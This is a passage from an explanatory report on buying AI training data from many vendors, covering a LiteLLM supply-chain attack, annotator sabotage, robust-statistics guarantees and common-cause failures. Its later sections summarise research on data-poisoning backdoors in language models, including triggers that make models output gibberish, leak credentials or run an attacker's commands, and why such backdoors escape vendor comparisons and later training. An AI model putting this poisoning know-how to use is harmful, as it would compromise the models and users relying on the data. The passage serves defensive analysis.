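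A LiteLLM release normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in the office. That week the company had relaxed the rule so that one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. On 21 October the attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The check failed because one party controlled both identities, which is also why bought annotator accounts are a problem. Wang points out that the attacker could have switched the rule off anyway with the owner's token. The malicious release also reached LiteLLM's official container images, which had been safe in March.

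Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security firm Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. Within hours, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Wiz said this fitted a known crime in which thieves run AI services at their victims' expense. As of 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

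Money seems to have been the motive in March as well. Australian police have charged two men as alleged members of TeamPCP, and the group allegedly paid them in cryptocurrency, according to *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026). Attackers who want money have an obvious use for passwords and cloud accounts, but it is less clear how they would profit from making training data slightly worse.

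### The search for deliberate poisoning

A search of news coverage turned up no confirmed case of anyone deliberately poisoning a model through a paid data vendor. The closest is an account that an anonymous contractor gave Cox of working on models for various AI companies. The contractor said they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to sabotage training, and otherwise chose at random without paying attention. Cox doesn't name the vendor or report any independent check of the account.

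The contractor wasn't sure that the sabotage made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. That doubt is justified for average error. Suppose the contractor is one of the 2,000 annotators in the running example, each item is a choice between two answers, and one answer is clearly better. Someone who picks the worse answer for half of their 100 items and guesses on the rest will get about 75 wrong. α is then about 0.0075 at that vendor, and the wrong items are less than 0.04% of everything the buyer receives.

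Intent is sometimes visible in such data. Pure guessing produces about 50 wrong answers out of 100, with a standard deviation of five, so hardly anyone would get 75 wrong through laziness. A vendor that had a second person rate the same items could spot the sabotage. But if the contractor deliberately picked the worse answer on only ten items and guessed on the other 90, they would make 55 errors on average, which bad luck could easily explain. The vendor might still dismiss the contractor for careless work and never learn that ten of the errors were deliberate.

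According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider found that Scale kept project files for Google, Meta and xAI, including instructions and training data, in public Google Docs. Anyone with the link could open the files, and some were editable. Someone who changed the labelling instructions could have made every honest annotator on a project produce the same wrong answers, without bribing any of them or changing any items directly.

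Some people certainly want to poison AI models. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that a project called Poison Fountain openly asks website owners to help, but it targets the crawlers that collect data from the web.

### What the public record leaves out

These cases became public in different ways. Someone gave Inc internal documents, contractors talked to Cox without permission to speak to the press, and AlgorithmWatch's reporters went undercover. Vendors have little reason to volunteer this kind of information. A week after the March attack on LiteLLM, the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) noted that Mercor was the first organisation to officially acknowledge being a victim of TeamPCP's campaign. The attack may have exposed thousands of other organisations.

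Some kinds of failure are also more likely to become public. Gibberish is easy to recognise, and a gang that wants a ransom advertises what it has stolen. Mercor wrote to people because an intruder had downloaded their personal information. An altered training item exposes nobody's personal information, so a vendor that found one would probably have no similar reason to write to anyone. Competent poisoning would also be hard to notice. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that poisoning through vendors is rare.

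The reports also lack the figures needed to calculate α or ε, the quantities that matter most to the theory. Landymore mentions 800 spammers but not the total number of contributors, and Cox gives the size of the projects without a count of dismissals. The estimates of organisations exposed through LiteLLM don't include a count of data vendors.

Still, the whole-source assumption fits the spam and the AI-written answers badly. Nothing in even the harshest account of Scale's work for Google suggests that every contributor was a spammer. If contributors use AI as often as Cox's sources believe, a buyer with 20 vendors should expect some offenders at most of them. Counting each of those vendors as wholly corrupted would leave too many corrupted sources for the comparison methods to work.

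A buyer that wants a value for α will probably have to measure it by having trusted people recheck a random sample of each delivery. If they recheck 500 of a vendor's 10,000 items and find nothing wrong, the buyer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 60 of the 10,000 are bad, provided the checkers would recognise a bad item.

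## When vendors contain a few poisoned items

A vendor can pass such a recheck and still have a few dozen bad items. Whether the whole-source theorems cover these items depends on how many vendors have them.

If only a minority of vendors have poisoned items, the buyer can treat those vendors as wholly corrupted and the theorems still apply, but the guarantee is loose. Suppose three of the 20 vendors have five bad items each. Those 15 items can shift any frequency in the pooled data by at most 15/200,000, or 0.000075. The whole-source rate, ε/√m, is 20 times larger for three bad vendors, at 0.0015.

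The theorems guarantee nothing if half or more of the vendors have a poisoned item, even if each of those vendors has only one.

### How quickly scattered items reach most vendors

Suppose each item is bad with probability q, independently of the others. A vendor with m items is entirely clean with probability (1 − q)^m, so the chance that it has at least one bad item is

1 − (1 − q)^m.

With 10,000 items per vendor, this chance rises quickly.

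| Average number of bad items in all 200,000 | Chance that a given vendor has at least one | Expected number of such vendors, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 2 |
| 7 | 30% | 6 |
| 14 | 50% | 10 |
| 20 | 63% | 13 |
| 100 | 99% | 20 |

Fourteen bad items, or 0.007% of the data, are enough to reach about half the vendors. The buyer can be 95% sure that at least 11 vendors are clean only if the average number of bad items is about seven or fewer. But Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that a sample of m items probably has no bad ones if the rate of bad items is far below 1/m.

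An attacker who places one poisoned item at each of ten vendors needs even fewer items. *On Robust Mean Estimation under Coordinate-level Corruption* (2020) gives the general rule for tables of data. When an attacker can corrupt a share α of the entries, a method is safe if it tolerates a share of bad rows equal to α times the number of entries in a row. Here each vendor is a row of 10,000 items, and the ten poisoned items are one in 20,000 of the buyer's data. A method is therefore safe if it tolerates bad data from 10,000/20,000, or half, of the vendors.

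Bad items reach fewer vendors when they are clustered. A spammer's 100 items all arrive through one vendor, so the formula should count annotators instead of items. If 20 of 2,000 annotators (1%) are spammers, the chance that a vendor with 100 annotators has at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63% again. Given what contractors say about colleagues who use AI, 1% doesn't seem pessimistic. If each annotator is treated as a source instead of each vendor, the same 20 spammers are only 1% of the sources.

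### The same problem in tables of measurements

Statisticians know this problem from tables in which each row is a case, such as a car, and each column is a variable, such as weight. Classical robust statistics assumes that each row is entirely good or entirely bad, just as the whole-source assumption does for vendors. *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (Alqallaf, Van Aelst and colleagues, 2009) compares this rowwise model with a cellwise one, in which each cell goes bad independently. Under the cellwise model, fewer than half the rows are clean once the table has 14 columns if 5% of cells are bad, or 69 columns if 1% are bad.

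The formula is older than their paper. *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) traces it to seminar talks at ETH Zürich in the early 1980s, where Alfio Marazzi and Werner Stahel presented it as an open problem that the tools of the time seemed unable to handle.

Alqallaf and colleagues simulated data with 100 rows and 15 columns, then added a constant to a random 15% of the cells in each column, which left more than 90% of the rows with at least one bad cell. They tested three well-known estimators of the centre of the data, all designed for data in which only a minority of rows are bad. As the constant grew, the errors of two of them grew without limit. The third did even worse and crashed once the constant passed 7. Taking the median of each column separately worked well because every column was still 85% clean.

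That remedy doesn't directly work for vendors. It requires all the cells in a column to measure the same thing, but the 17th item from one vendor is unrelated to the 17th item from another. A buyer could create columns by sending the same items to several vendors. If three vendors grade each answer and each gets a random 2% wrong, the majority is wrong on about 0.12% of answers. But the buyer pays three times for each answer, and an attacker who compromises two of the vendors can corrupt the same answers at both.

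Newer cellwise methods also use the relationships between columns. Hubert and colleagues give two examples from a dataset of cars. One car's time to reach 60 miles per hour is listed as 0 seconds, an obvious error. The listed width of a Fiat 500 Abarth looks ordinary on its own, but a method that predicts each cell from the rest of its row flags it because it doesn't fit the car's top speed and acceleration. A vendor's items are separate draws, so the other 9,999 provide little evidence about whether a particular answer should have passed.

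Methods for scattered corruption must also handle concentrated corruption. *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (2023) makes this point about tables. Any upper limit on the share of bad rows that a method can tolerate also applies to the share of bad cells, because an attacker can always put the bad cells in the same rows. Similarly, an attacker who can change 10% of all items anywhere may make all of those changes in two vendors' data.

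### When all the vendors are wrong together

In the earlier median example, the true pass rate was 0.5, and two vendors that passed everything moved the median by only 0.0007. Suppose instead that an attacker turns a random 2% of every vendor's items into passes. Each vendor's expected share of passes becomes 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.51. The pooled mean is then about 0.51, and so is the median, because all 20 vendors' shares are too high by the same amount on average. No vendor stands out, and larger deliveries only cluster the shares more tightly around 0.51.

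The attack takes 4,000 bad items. If the attacker had put them all in one vendor's data, that vendor would have reported about 0.70. The pooled mean would still have been 0.51, but the median would have moved by only about 0.0003.

The next table does the same for 20,000 bad items, or 10% of the data, all of them random items turned into passes.

| Where the bad items are | Shift of the pooled mean | Expected shift of the median |
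|---|---|---|
| All the items at 2 vendors | 0.05 | 0.0007 |
| 40% of the items at 5 vendors | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 20% of the items at 10 vendors | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 18% of the items at 11 vendors | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 10% of the items at all 20 vendors | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With 11 vendors affected, the median is worse than the mean. The affected vendors are a majority, so the median falls among them, and the nine clean vendors have little effect on it. An attacker who knows the buyer uses the median would therefore want to reach just over half the vendors.

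### When comparing vendors is worth the trouble

Even when bad vendors are a minority, comparison isn't always much help. Suppose a fraction ε of the vendors each have a share α of bad items. The bad share of the pooled data is εα, so pooling everything biases any frequency by at most εα. A good whole-source method limits the error to about ε/√m, however many items the bad vendors corrupt. The second figure is smaller only if

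α > 1/√m.

The fraction of bad vendors cancels out. With 10,000 items per vendor, the threshold is 1%, or 100 items.

| Items from each source | Threshold for α | Bad items per source at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (one annotator) | 10% | 10 |
| 10,000 (one vendor) | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

This rule is an original derivation, not a published theorem, and it ignores constant factors and sampling error. It rests on the familiar fact that an honest vendor's number of passes varies by chance. For 10,000 items, the standard deviation is 50. If an attacker changes fewer than about 100 items, the vendor still looks much like an honest one, so no comparison can reliably identify it. Jain and Orlitsky use the same fact to show that bad sources that stay within a few standard deviations of the truth can move the overall average only by about ε/√m.

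The bribed annotator at vendor 7, who poisons 100 of 10,000 items, is right at the threshold, where comparing vendors would do about as well as pooling. If two vendors each have ten bad annotators, α is 0.1 and pooling could give a bias as large as 0.01, while a good comparison of vendors would give about 0.001.

Numerical results for the median give roughly the same threshold. With two bad vendors out of 20, the mean and the median shift by about the same amount until α reaches 1%. Beyond that, the median's shift levels off at 0.0007, while the mean's keeps growing, reaching 0.05 when α is 1. Because the median is slightly noisier than the mean, it is the better choice only when α is about 2% or higher.

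The threshold would be much higher under the proven guarantees. Jain and Orlitsky's proof limits the error to about 0.076 in this example, and pooling's error is at most 0.1α, so the proof shows an advantage over pooling only if α is above 0.76. Even without the large constant, the extra logarithmic factor in fast algorithms raises the threshold from 1% to about 1.5%.

Below the threshold, the buyer may as well pool the data, since the bias is at most ε/√m. This bound applies to average error, however, and some targeted attacks need far fewer than 100 items.

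### Counting scattered errors as ordinary differences

A buyer can still get a guarantee when nearly all vendors have some bad items, by counting those items toward η, the allowed difference between sources. Qiao and Valiant introduced η to cover innocent differences, but their proof holds whatever the cause.

Suppose a fault replaces each of a vendor's items with probability α, independently of the rest, and the replacements are independent draws from some bad distribution. The vendor's items are then independent draws from a mixture that is 1 − α honest and α bad. Whatever the bad part looks like, the mixture is within α of the honest distribution. If the honest distribution is within η of the target, the mixture is within η + α. So the buyer can count this vendor as a good one with a larger η, and keep ε for vendors that are bad throughout. The error is then of order

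η + α + ε/√m.

If honest differences are 0.03, 2% of items are bad at every vendor, and two vendors are wholly hostile, the three terms are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.001 respectively. The scattered bad items add 20 times as much as the hostile vendors. Larger deliveries shrink only the hostile-vendor term.

The constants are again unhelpful because Qiao and Valiant's proof multiplies the first two terms by six, so the 2% of bad items could add 0.12 to the error. If no vendor is hostile throughout, pooling the data limits the error from the same items to 0.02. The theorem is more useful as evidence that the error grows in proportion to α instead of jumping as soon as most vendors are affected.

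No method can remove the α term. Suppose every vendor reports about 0.51, and the buyer knows that a random 2% of the items are bad. The true rate could be 0.50 if the bad items are all passes, or 0.5204 if they are all fails, since 0.98 × 0.5204 is also 0.51. The buyer would receive the same mix of data either way, so the best guess is the midpoint, which is off by about 0.01 in both cases.

The argument also requires the corrupted items to be chosen at random. An attacker who reads the items first can choose to overwrite only the fails, which raises a vendor's pass rate from 0.50 to 0.52, twice the shift from random overwriting. The vendor's items are then no longer independent draws, so Qiao and Valiant's theorem doesn't cover them.

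### The limits for a single dataset

If every vendor has the same mix of good and bad items, knowing which vendor an item came from doesn't help the buyer tell whether it is bad. The buyer effectively has one dataset of 200,000 items, and two classical results limit what any learner can do with it.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied an attacker who can replace each item with probability α but can't choose which ones. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below α/(1 − α), so 90% accuracy requires less than about 9% bad data. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, let the attacker see the whole dataset before choosing which items to replace, which raises the limit to 2α. Both limits apply to almost any learning task, however much data the learner has.

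Suppose the buyer wants to train an automatic grader and has two candidates that differ only on answers with a rounding slip, which one passes and the other fails. The attacker controls a random 2% of the items, or 4,000. If 2.04% of genuine answers have a rounding slip, the remaining 196,000 items include about 4,000 of them, all correctly labelled. The attacker uses its 4,000 items for more such answers, all wrongly labelled. The buyer now has about 4,000 items supporting each candidate and nothing else to distinguish them. If it picks the wrong one, the grader will be wrong on 2.04% of genuine answers, which is α/(1 − α) for α = 2%.

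Buying twice as much data gives the buyer 8,000 votes on each side.

An attacker who can choose which items to poison does better. Suppose 4% of genuine answers, or 8,000 items, contain rounding slips. The attacker finds half of them and reverses their labels. The votes are again tied at 4,000 each, but a wrong choice now produces an error of 4%, or 2α.

The proof that merging vendors' data is unsafe relies on a similar tie, which the buyer could break by separating the vendors. Here each vendor supplies about 200 right labels and 200 wrong ones, so every delivery has the same tie even when the vendors are kept separate.

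Both limits assume that the grader always gives the same verdict on the same answer. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) worked out what a learner can achieve if the grader may randomize its verdicts. In the example, a grader that tosses a coin for each rounding slip is wrong on only half of them on average, whichever candidate is right.

| Attacker's power | Best error with fixed verdicts | Best error with randomised verdicts | The same two limits at α = 0.02 |
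|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a random share α | α/(1 − α) | Half of α/(1 − α) | 2.04% and 1.02% |
| Chooses which share α to replace | 2α | 1.5α | 4% and 3% |
| Chooses a share α but changes only labels | 2α | α | 4% and 2% |

The last row describes a buyer who writes the questions, collects the answers and pays vendors only to grade them. Even when the attacker can replace whole items, a learner can get its error down to α if it has enough clean, unlabelled examples to know what genuine inputs look like. Blanc points out that the coin is needed only when individual inputs appear many times in the data, as the rounding slips do if they count as one input. Otherwise, a learner can convert the randomised grader into a fixed one with about the same error. So 2α is too pessimistic for many real tasks, but every figure in the table is still proportional to α.

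The limits are also roughly achievable. Blanc, Huang and colleagues note that a learner with unlimited computing time can get its error down to order α against either attacker by finding the candidate that agrees with the most data. When computing time is limited, the attacker's ability to choose items can matter far more. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they constructed tasks that a fast learner can master when the attacker controls a random share of the items. If the attacker can choose which items to corrupt, no fast learner reaches 51% accuracy, even when the share is a hundredth as large. They built these tasks for the proof from functions that look random to any fast algorithm, so ordinary grading probably doesn't resemble them.

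Buying only good examples, such as model answers, makes the buyer more vulnerable. In one of Kearns and Li's constructions, an answer passes if it meets one essential criterion, and the learner has to work out which of several criteria that is. Suppose there are 11 criteria, and 90% of the genuine model answers meet all of them. The other 10% each miss one of the ten optional criteria, spread evenly, so about 1% of the answers miss any particular one. If an attacker adds about 1% of answers that miss the essential criterion, the learner can't distinguish it from the optional ones. If the buyer also had examples of failing answers, Kearns and Li's general argument would rule out 90% accuracy only if the attacker controlled at least about 9% of the data.

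## Targeted attacks that need very few items

All the guarantees and limits so far concern average error or the distance between two distributions, but an attacker may not care about either. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and it can cause harm while barely changing the average error.

Suppose the buyer trains an automatic grader, and a theorem guarantees that it will be wrong on at most 0.1% of answers, or 1,000 in a million. The grader makes 500 ordinary mistakes per million. An attacker has also taught it to pass any answer that contains a certain phrase, and ten bad answers in the million contain it. These ten raise the error rate from 0.05% to 0.051%, so the guarantee still holds even though the grader passes every bad answer that contains the phrase.

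A trigger that appears in a share p of inputs adds at most p to the error rate, so a 0.1% guarantee allows complete failure on any trigger rarer than one input in 1,000. With two hostile vendors out of 20, no method can guarantee an estimate closer than 0.00035, which still allows a trigger that affects 350 answers in a million. Also, p is the trigger's share of only the inputs that the buyer expects, and once the grader is in use, the attacker can submit the trigger as often as it likes.

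Ordinary testing is unlikely to help. If one answer in 100,000 contains the phrase, a test on 10,000 answers has about a 10% chance of including even one.

### Why a few items can be enough

In the rounding-slip example, the attacker had to match about 4,000 correctly labelled items. If an attack uses a trigger phrase that no honest annotator ever writes, there are no such items to match. Buying more clean data doesn't change that, so the number of poisoned items needed may hardly depend on the amount of clean data.

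The model also needs spare capacity to learn the extra rule. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves that a backdoor attack can succeed if and only if the class of models can memorise a suitable set of triggered inputs on top of the correct rule. If the class can memorise k such sets, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once. Large language models presumably have plenty of spare capacity.

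*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) exactly solves a very small case, a single artificial neuron that learns from poisoned data. Poisoning changes the neuron's accuracy on clean inputs by an amount on the order of the poisoned share squared, which is about 1.6 in a million if 250 of 200,000 items are poisoned. An attacker with fewer items needs a stronger, and so more conspicuous, trigger. Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times as strong if the model can't adapt its internal features to the data, but only about three times as strong if it can. Because the share still matters in this model, the result only partly explains why a fixed number of items might be enough.

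### The near-constant number

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

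The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest in the standard set-up. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The team tested no number between 100 and 250, so the number required could still have risen with model size within that range.

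They also continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The backdoor hardly affected ordinary performance. On eight standard benchmarks, a poisoned version scored within one percentage point of the original.

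The buyer's 200,000 items are more like a fine-tuning set, which developers use to adapt an existing model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. That number rose by only three or four according to a curve they fitted to the results, though they caution that other curves could fit as well. When they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at every dataset size.

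Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share of the training text at random and found that performance on clean text worsened roughly as a power of that share. So if a dataset grows while the number of poisoned documents stays at 250, the harm to average performance should shrink, but the backdoor may remain.

### Whether harder behaviour needs more items

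Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as a policy for stealing data. Souly and colleagues had left that question open, and later experiments suggest their caution was justified.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model to leak the user's credentials once the date reached a chosen year. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750, and success became common only at about 1,000. Near the threshold, chance strongly affected the results. Four runs on the same mix of data finished with almost identical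 training losses, yet the backdoor worked on 23% of triggered requests in one and 99.7% in another. A developer monitoring the average loss would not have noticed the backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a harder attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command, and they counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared in any of 32 attempts.

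The attack never worked with 250 documents, and with 2,500 it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. With about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the training data, the largest model ran the command on 92.7% of prompts for a trigger that occurs naturally in some users' requests, and on 10.5% for a rare string. It isn't clear whether the number of documents or their share of the training data matters. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rate was 20.8% in a smaller model and 0.8% in the largest, but these were single runs on different amounts of data, and results varied a lot from run to run.

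An attack's success depends on which examples are poisoned as well as how many. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports experiments in which the success rate ranged from 3% to 80% with the same number of poisoned examples, depending on which ones carried the trigger. Most experiments choose these examples at random, so an attacker who chooses well might need fewer than those experiments suggest.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

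Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor. Correcting the behaviour directly was much more effective. After about 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo worked less than 30% of the time, and similar training almost eliminated the one in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. However, a buyer usually wouldn't know which behaviour to correct, as the researchers did.

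Evidence is mixed on whether later clean training stops an attack. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, disabled a backdoor from an earlier stage. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which covers targeted attacks on reasoning models, further clean training reduced the attack's success rate only from 81% to 80%, and preference training reduced it from 60% to 56% in another test.

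In the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, clean fine-tuning raised the success rate for the naturally occurring trigger from 30.2% to 92.0% in the largest model. The model had to learn the format of an agent's conversation before it could act on what it had picked up from the poisoned documents. Preference training and reinforcement learning then made almost no difference. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) also reports that clean reinforcement learning preserved much of the success that remained after clean fine-tuning. A buyer can't safely assume that later training will remove the effects of a poisoned delivery.

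### 250 documents among 20 vendors

Suppose an attacker spreads 250 poisoned documents evenly over the buyer's 20 vendors. Each delivery then contains 12 or 13 of them, about 0.125% of its items. Even if each one turns a fail into a pass, a vendor's number of passes rises by at most 13. That increase is well within chance variation, and no vendor stands out.

The whole-source theorems guarantee nothing here, and discarding a few vendors wouldn't help much. The buyer would have to drop about 12 of the 20 to get down to 100 poisoned documents, the number at which the attack failed in the experiments.

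Now suppose that all 250 poisoned items come from vendor 7. Only one vendor in 20 is bad, which is well within the limit of Konstantinov and colleagues' guarantee. The buyer could remove the poison by discarding vendor 7 and would lose only 5% of its data, but it would first need evidence that vendor 7 is the source.

The poisoned items are 2.5% of vendor 7's delivery, so they can change its pass rate, or any candidate grader's error rate on its data, by at most 0.025. In the earlier examples, Konstantinov and colleagues' filter had a threshold of 0.053, and Jain and Orlitsky's method ignored differences below about 0.068, so both would probably keep vendor 7. If the attacker passes 60% of the poisoned items, as honest annotators do, the pass rate needn't change at all. The model could have the backdoor even though the guarantees on average error would still be true.

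The next table applies numbers from experiments to the buyer's purchase. The experiments used different models and kinds of training, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

| Backdoor | Poisoned items | Per vendor, if spread over 20 | Share of one delivery, if all at one vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to German (Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning) | 50–90 | 3–5 | 0.5–0.9% |
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues, training from scratch) | 250 | 12–13 | 2.5% |
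| Leaking credentials (Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning) | About 1,000 | 50 | 10% |

Comparison becomes worthwhile at about 100 bad items per vendor. None of these attacks reaches that number if its items are spread over all 20 vendors, and the German attack doesn't reach it even if all its items come from a single vendor.

Concentrating the items is probably easier for the attacker. Three annotators at vendor 7 could produce all 250, but an even spread requires someone at every vendor, unless one event or one upstream source reaches them all. (An outsider who relied on comments on web pages would have to post on between 100,000 and a million of them to get 250 documents into a training set, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026).)

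The buyer could look for unusual phrases instead of unusual pass rates. A phrase that appears 250 times in vendor 7's data and nowhere else is easy to find if the buyer knows which phrase to count. A buyer who doesn't know will find many phrases unique to one vendor, because honest vendors also have their own product names, templates and annotators with favourite expressions. If the attacker spreads the items evenly across vendors, the phrase appears in every vendor's data and looks like common usage.

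Rechecking items at random is more promising. If trusted people recheck 500 items from each vendor, they should see about 12 of the 250 poisoned ones, whether these are spread out or all at vendor 7. The chance of seeing none of them is about three in a million. The checkers must still recognise the poisoned items, however. Gibberish is obvious, but a sensible-looking answer containing an odd phrase may not be.

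An incident could also reveal the trigger. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that when attackers plant a backdoor through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including triggered ones, can reconstruct the condition that sets it off. The buyer could then search the deliveries for matching items and find out who supplied them. But having the model's weights doesn't give the buyer those examples, and by the time an incident provides them, the backdoor has already done some harm.

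### What a guarantee would have to count

None of this contradicts the theorems, which do not guarantee protection for every rare input. The backdoors that needed only 50 to 250 items were also simple, and a more ambitious attack may need more. If those items all came from one vendor, they could stand out, since 1,000 of them would be a tenth of its delivery. But if the attacker spread them over 20 vendors, each would deliver only 50.

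A guarantee against targeted harm would have to apply to each prediction separately, because an average can hide failures on a rare trigger. It would also have to count poisoned items across the whole purchase instead of counting bad vendors. Certificates that count poisoned items take this form. For example, one might state that the grader would give a particular answer the same mark even if an attacker had changed any 250 of the 200,000 items. A limit of 13 bad items per vendor would not keep the total within 250, because it allows 260 across 20 vendors.

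*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) shows when such guarantees are possible in principle. The attacker knows which input it wants the model to get wrong and may change some of the training data. A learner can still do well and certify its predictions if the number of items the attacker can change grows more slowly than the dataset, but if that number grows in proportion to the dataset, the attacker may be able to push the expected error on its chosen input up to 100%.

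An attacker who can poison only 250 items, however much data the buyer collects, falls on the favourable side of that line. Extra clean data did little to stop the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments, which used ordinary training, but it could help a learner built to limit the influence of any small group of items. The buyer would have to choose how many poisoned items the learner should withstand, and a limit of 250 would not cover the roughly 1,000 that taught a model to leak credentials.

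## When one failure compromises several suppliers

An attacker who wants to poison items at all 20 vendors could bribe someone at each one or break into one service they all use. Breaking into the service is probably easier.

The theorems allow bad vendors to collude but require that the bad vendors be a minority, so the buyer needs a reason to believe that they are. The usual reason is that the vendors are separate companies, so ten of them are very unlikely to go bad at once. But if they share a weak point, a single failure could compromise all ten.

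### The chance that half the vendors fail

Suppose each of the 20 vendors has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that exactly k are compromised is C(20, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(20 − k), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k vendors from 20. The chance that at least 10 are compromised is the sum of this for k from 10 to 20, which is about 1 in 90 million.

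A single event, such as a malicious update to software that every vendor runs, could also compromise all 20 at once. If that event has a 0.5% chance of happening, the chance that ten or more vendors are bad rises to about 1 in 200, more than 400,000 times higher than without the event.

A buyer who audits vendors one at a time would hardly notice the difference, because each vendor's own risk rises only from 5% to about 5.5%.

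Buying from more vendors doesn't help if the new ones run the same software. With 40 vendors, the chance that at least half are bad is about 1 in 2 quadrillion if they fail independently, but still 1 in 200 if they share the software. Konstantinov and colleagues note that if the number of corrupted sources stays fixed while the total grows, the attacker slows learning by at most a constant factor. A shared weak point violates that condition because the number of bad vendors grows with the total.

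### Common-cause models in engineering

Reliability engineers have worked on shared failures for decades, because safety systems often rely on duplicate pumps, valves and sensors. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, note that a shared cause can defeat this redundancy. They credit the nuclear industry with leading the work, beginning with a 1975 study of reactor safety.

Their material covers two simple models that also apply to vendors. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable every component at once. In the example above, β is about 0.5/5.5, or 9%. Even with a much smaller β, these shared causes would account for most of the chance that all the vendors fail together. If each vendor's total risk is 5% and β is 0.1%, the chance that all 20 fail together is about 1 in 20,000.

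The binomial failure rate model is less drastic, because when a shock occurs, each component fails with some fixed probability. This is closer to the LiteLLM attack of March 2026, which did not affect users who didn't install or upgrade the library that day. The next table keeps the 0.5% chance of a shock and varies each vendor's chance of being compromised if a shock occurs.

| Chance that the shock compromises a given vendor | Chance that ten or more of 20 are bad |
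|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 200 |
| 50% | 1 in 340 |
| 30% | 1 in 4,200 |
| 20% | 1 in 77,000 |
| No shock possible | 1 in 90 million |

So even a shock that most vendors survive can matter more than all the independent failures put together.

Engineers can estimate β from long records of equipment failures. No such record exists for data vendors, so any figure for them, including the 0.5% used here, is a guess. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, groups components that have a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A buyer could group vendors in much the same way without knowing any probabilities.

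### Separate work with the same mistakes

Vendors that share no software or staff can still fail together if the work itself leads people into the same errors. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. Its reliability calculations assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

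Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide whether radar reflections justified launching an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and checked its output against a reference program they had good reason to trust.

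Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests at these rates. They failed together on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. By chance alone, we would expect less than one shared failure. Adding one of the other Virginia programs and taking a majority vote would still have left at least 325 tests without a correct majority, so the buyer would have done slightly better with the first Virginia program alone.

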